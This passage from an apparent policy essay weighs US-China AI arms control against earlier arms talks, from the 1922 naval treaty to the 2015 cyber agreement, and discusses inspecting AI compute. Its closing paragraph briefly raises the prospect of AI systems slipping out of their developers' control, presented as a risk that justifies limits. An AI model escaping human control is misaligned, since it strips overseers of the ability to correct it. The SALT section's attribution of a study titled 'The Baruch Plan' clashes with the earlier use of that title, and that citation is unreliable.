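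Inspections would pose different risks to the two countries. The United States has the better methods, so Chinese inspectors would learn more of commercial and military value from American sites than Americans would from Chinese ones. A larger lead would make that imbalance worse. China is the more closed society, so Washington would learn less from its newspapers and company reports and would want more intrusive visits.

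This could shorten Gan's pause. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to detect cheating faster, which usually requires more access. A country might refuse that extra access long before month 18.9, even if the inspections were free.

Coe and Vaynman suggest two remedies that could apply here. A trusted third party could inspect both countries and report only whether each was complying, although either might suspect it of spying for the other. Better remote sensing could also reduce the need for visits, as satellites did for missiles. But satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so the two governments would also need something like the sealed checking facilities now being designed.

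## What unequal powers accepted in earlier arms talks

McGuire argues partly from history. He claims that leaders do not sign away their overall lead in a critical technology, and that followers accept limits only after deciding that they have lost the race. Five negotiations between unequal powers from 1921 to 1996, and the 2015 cyber agreement between Barack Obama and Xi, can test both claims. The leaders did usually protect what they were best at, but most of the followers that signed did so because they found the terms acceptable, not because they thought they had lost.

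### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, had estimated in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's envoy, offered to give up the US lead in atomic weapons. His speech to a United Nations commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. Any country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge, but only after the controls were working.

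Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed. He also refused to give up the veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Each order left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs, with no date set for giving them up. The United States would have had to give up its bombs first under Gromyko's, without knowing whether Soviet scientists were still building theirs. It was also bringing its soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army.

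On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

A better offer might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. His files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he shifted his position slightly in November 1946, when he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any checks at all. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

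The Americans were not wholly sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the report on which Baruch based his plan, called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

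The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb made Stalin hurry to build his own rather than negotiate, which counts against McGuire's expectation that a wide lead will make the follower willing to talk. McGuire could answer that Stalin never thought he had lost. The Soviet Union had no bomb, but it needed only about three years to catch up, and Stalin's spies were shortening that time. If that is right, Washington would have to convince Beijing that China could not catch up at all, which is much harder than getting 18 or 24 months ahead.

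The episode also points to a risk in Plan A. Baruch said another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. Once the knowledge had spread and the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized a plant might need only 12 months. Plan A would publish American methods early. This is more generous than Baruch's offer and might be more likely to be accepted, but it would also shorten the time another country needs to catch up.

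### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, Japan accepted a smaller navy than its rivals in return for limits on theirs. The United States had been planning a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Britain and Japan were planning to respond, but none of the three wanted to pay for the buildup. President Warren Harding also saw a chance to win votes by championing arms limitation, according to a U.S. Navy history.

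The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. The Americans agreed to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, the British 23 and the Japanese 17.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of the treaty's 60. Its planners expected to fight the American fleet in two halves, one from each ocean. If the United States had ten battleships, Japan would meet the first five with seven ships under its preferred ratio, but only six under the treaty. The planners thought six were too few to win the first battle and still have enough ships for the second.

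The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, overruled them. By one estimate, Japan had 55 per cent as many of these ships as the United States and 18 per cent of American economic output, so it was bound to lose a shipbuilding race. Katō also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. This case fits McGuire's claim about followers well.

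But in return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in its own region. McGuire's plan offers China nothing comparable.

Britain's case weakens his claim about leaders. It had the largest navy in the world but signed a treaty accepting equality with the United States, because it could not afford to stay ahead. So a country may give up a lead it expects to lose anyway, and an American president who thought China was about to catch up might do the same.

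The limits on battleships held fairly well until the mid-1930s. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, and the navies began competing to build the largest cruisers allowed. A cap on compute could start a similar contest in algorithms.

Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as an insult. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's messages, so the American negotiators knew the lowest figure Tokyo would accept and held out for it. The tactic was clever, but it left Katō's supporters with a worse deal to defend at home. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the treaty favoured Japan because it restrained a country that could build far more ships. His side lost the argument, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty expired two years later. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference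 100 Years Later* calls the conference "but a truce", though that truce lasted about 13 years, longer than the decade Plan A asks for.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

McGuire says nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had "zero substantive results" before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, and that China's leaders have never had a comparable experience.

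"Zero" is a slight exaggeration. Both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent, and both had stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958. The test ban also had causes older than the crisis. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb spread fallout over more than 11,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed talks the next year. American public support for a ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957, as people learned that fallout was getting into milk. The crisis probably helped the two governments agree on a ban they had been discussing for eight years.

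The Soviet Union was far behind when it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, with about 4,000 warheads to America's 28,000. It had not conceded the arms race, and the treaty did not require it to stop competing. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Both governments had wanted to ban underground tests too, but they could not agree on inspections. The United States insisted on them to tell small explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies. Underground testing was also an American strength. Only 22 underground tests took place between 1951 and 1958, all of them American.

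China had not yet tested a bomb when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, so the ban would have hurt it much more than the countries that had already tested hundreds. It denounced the treaty as a fraud by the nuclear powers, refused to sign, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Its suspicion had some basis, because during the talks the Americans had sounded out Khrushchev about acting together against the Chinese programme, though he showed no interest.

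### SALT I, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years and allowed the Soviet Union more of them than the United States.

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missiles on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |

The Americans accepted these numbers because they were ahead in warheads, which the agreement did not count. They had begun to fit their missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile. The United States therefore had roughly twice as many warheads on fewer missiles. The agreement also did not cover American long-range bombers.

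This advantage did not last. A leader that keeps its best technology out of a treaty also leaves the follower free to copy it. The Soviet Union began testing multiple warheads in 1973 and soon put them on missiles much larger than the American ones. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that these missiles could destroy American ones on the ground. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with multiple warheads would be like.

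Moscow waited to negotiate until it had almost as many long-range land missiles as the United States. In 1965 it had about a quarter as many, and in 1967 it put off an American proposal for talks. Talks opened in late 1969. This is the best evidence for the view that the side that is behind will bargain only at rough parity.

A companion treaty on missile defence is harder for McGuire to explain. It limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. The Soviet Union had built a system first, around Moscow, but most experts thought the American technology was better, and the United States agreed not to exploit that lead. The lead was of little use because a nationwide American defence would have pushed the Soviet Union to build even more missiles. McGuire could fairly reply that the United States kept its overall nuclear strength.

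Congress disliked the unequal numbers and asked that future agreements give the two countries equal limits. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study published that year, had anticipated a second round of talks that would curb the arms race further. The second treaty, in 1979, set equal limits, but the Senate never approved it.

### China and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996

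China kept testing nuclear weapons while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a ban on all nuclear explosions. It carried out its 45th and last test on 29 July 1996, by which time the United States had carried out more than 1,000. China then announced that it would stop testing, and it signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

China was still far behind, but it had probably learned what it needed to make smaller warheads for its newer missiles. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and planned to maintain its weapons with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. The treaty did not restrict these methods, in which the United States led.

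Beijing feared that the United States would use its intelligence to demand inspections of Chinese sites, so it also won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve each inspection.

The treaty is still not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not. China has carried out no confirmed test since 1996, although American officials have raised suspicions about activity at its test site. McGuire calls China's record on arms control commitments poor, but China seems to have kept this one for 30 years, even though the treaty does not yet fully bind it. That may have been easy, since China had already finished its tests.

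### The present build-up and the 2015 cyber agreement

China now has an estimated 620 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing says that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it joins any talks on limits. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan, though four months later it agreed to the statement on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Kimmel thinks China is rushing to match the United States instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and that it will probably do the same in AI.

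According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. SALT and the two test bans partly support this view. But nobody knows whether Beijing would negotiate even if its AI matched that of the US.

The 2015 cyber agreement is the closest precedent for an American deal with China over software. That September, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for its companies. The United States had more secrets to lose. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, at which American agencies excel, so here too the deal did not limit the leading power's strength.

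Pressure seems to have helped bring about the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, and it was preparing sanctions as Xi's visit approached. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but that the fall had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

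Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable". He is right about enforcement, because whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the hackers' intent. To prove a violation, Washington had to show that Chinese officials had stolen a file and that they had done it to help a company. An AI agreement that banned models built "for military purposes" would also require proof of intent. Limiting the number of chips in a building would avoid this problem.

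### When followers signed

The table compares the followers' situations and what each text left unrestricted.

| Case | The follower's situation | Its decision | Left unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | Expected to lose a race | Signed, left after 14 years | Number of cruisers |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Expected its own bomb within years | Refused | American bombs, until controls worked |
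| Soviet Union, 1963 | Behind, but could go on testing | Signed | Underground tests |
| China, 1963 | Had not tested a bomb | Refused | Underground tests |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | Level or ahead in launchers | Signed | Multiple warheads, bombers |
| China, 1996 | Had finished its tests | Signed, has not ratified | Computer simulation |
| China, 2015 | Faced sanctions | Agreed, compliance disputed | Spying for national security |

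McGuire claims that followers sign only after they give up, but among the cases in the table, that is true only of Japan. The two countries that refused still needed what the agreement would have taken away. A follower could sign while far behind if it could reach its own goals within the rules, as the Soviet Union did in 1963 and China did in 1996. The 1972 agreement is the only case in which rough parity clearly mattered.

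His claim about leading powers is better supported. Except for Britain in 1922 and the limits on missile defence, no leading power gave up a major advantage it could have kept. This should worry supporters of Plan A more than it worries him, because they want the United States to do something with almost no precedent.

A crisis played a large part only in the 1963 test ban, which followed the Cuban missile crisis. In 1922 the cost of battleships was enough to bring countries to an agreement. The Cuban crisis also left the Soviet Union feeling humiliated by its weakness, and it built missiles so quickly that it had overtaken the United States in launchers by 1972. A frightening AI incident could likewise persuade Beijing to accept limits, race harder, or both.

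These cases are few, and most involve one type of weapon, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the bombs and ordered the battleships, so they could decide to stop building them. Private companies build most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. An American president who wanted to copy Baruch's offer would first need the power to bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Beijing probably has more control over its companies than Washington does, so it might doubt an American promise more than the United States doubted a Soviet one.

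AI also changes much faster than the weapons covered by earlier talks. The test ban took eight years from Khrushchev's proposal to the signing, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. A battleship could serve for decades, but rivals can overtake a leading AI model within months. When the Americans left multiple warheads out of SALT, they had several years before the Soviet Union deployed its own, whereas a technique left out of an AI agreement might keep them ahead for six to nine months.

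AI is also harder to count than warships or missile silos. Neither treaty needed inspectors, because spies could recognise a warship under construction by its guns and armour, and satellites could count silos. But satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, and they cannot see how capable an AI model is. Two data centres that look the same from above may contain models a year apart in ability.

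Governments have nearly always failed to limit technologies, such as drones and cyber weapons, that look the same in civilian and military use and are spread throughout the economy. These are the hardest cases of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Nuclear power also looks much like a weapons programme, but it is confined to a few isolated plants, so countries can let inspectors in. A limit on military AI would be one of the hardest cases, but a limit on the largest data centres might be closer to the nuclear case because there are few of them.

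It is also harder to know when a country has enough AI than when it has enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a country can survive an attack and strike back, and they see no such plateau for AI. The nuclear plateau helps explain why China could stop testing after 45 explosions. A country that wants to stay ahead of every rival will never have enough AI, but Beijing may if it wants AI mainly for factories and hospitals.

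Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos quoted by Summerscales, asks whether AI is now where the bomb was in September 1945. One difference is that China already has advanced models, so the United States has no monopoly to offer. The American position may be worse today in another respect. In 1945 the United States was safe from its own bombs as long as it handled them carefully, but AI companies warn that they could lose control of their systems. If they are right, the United States has a reason to stop developing more advanced AI that Truman did not have with the bomb.
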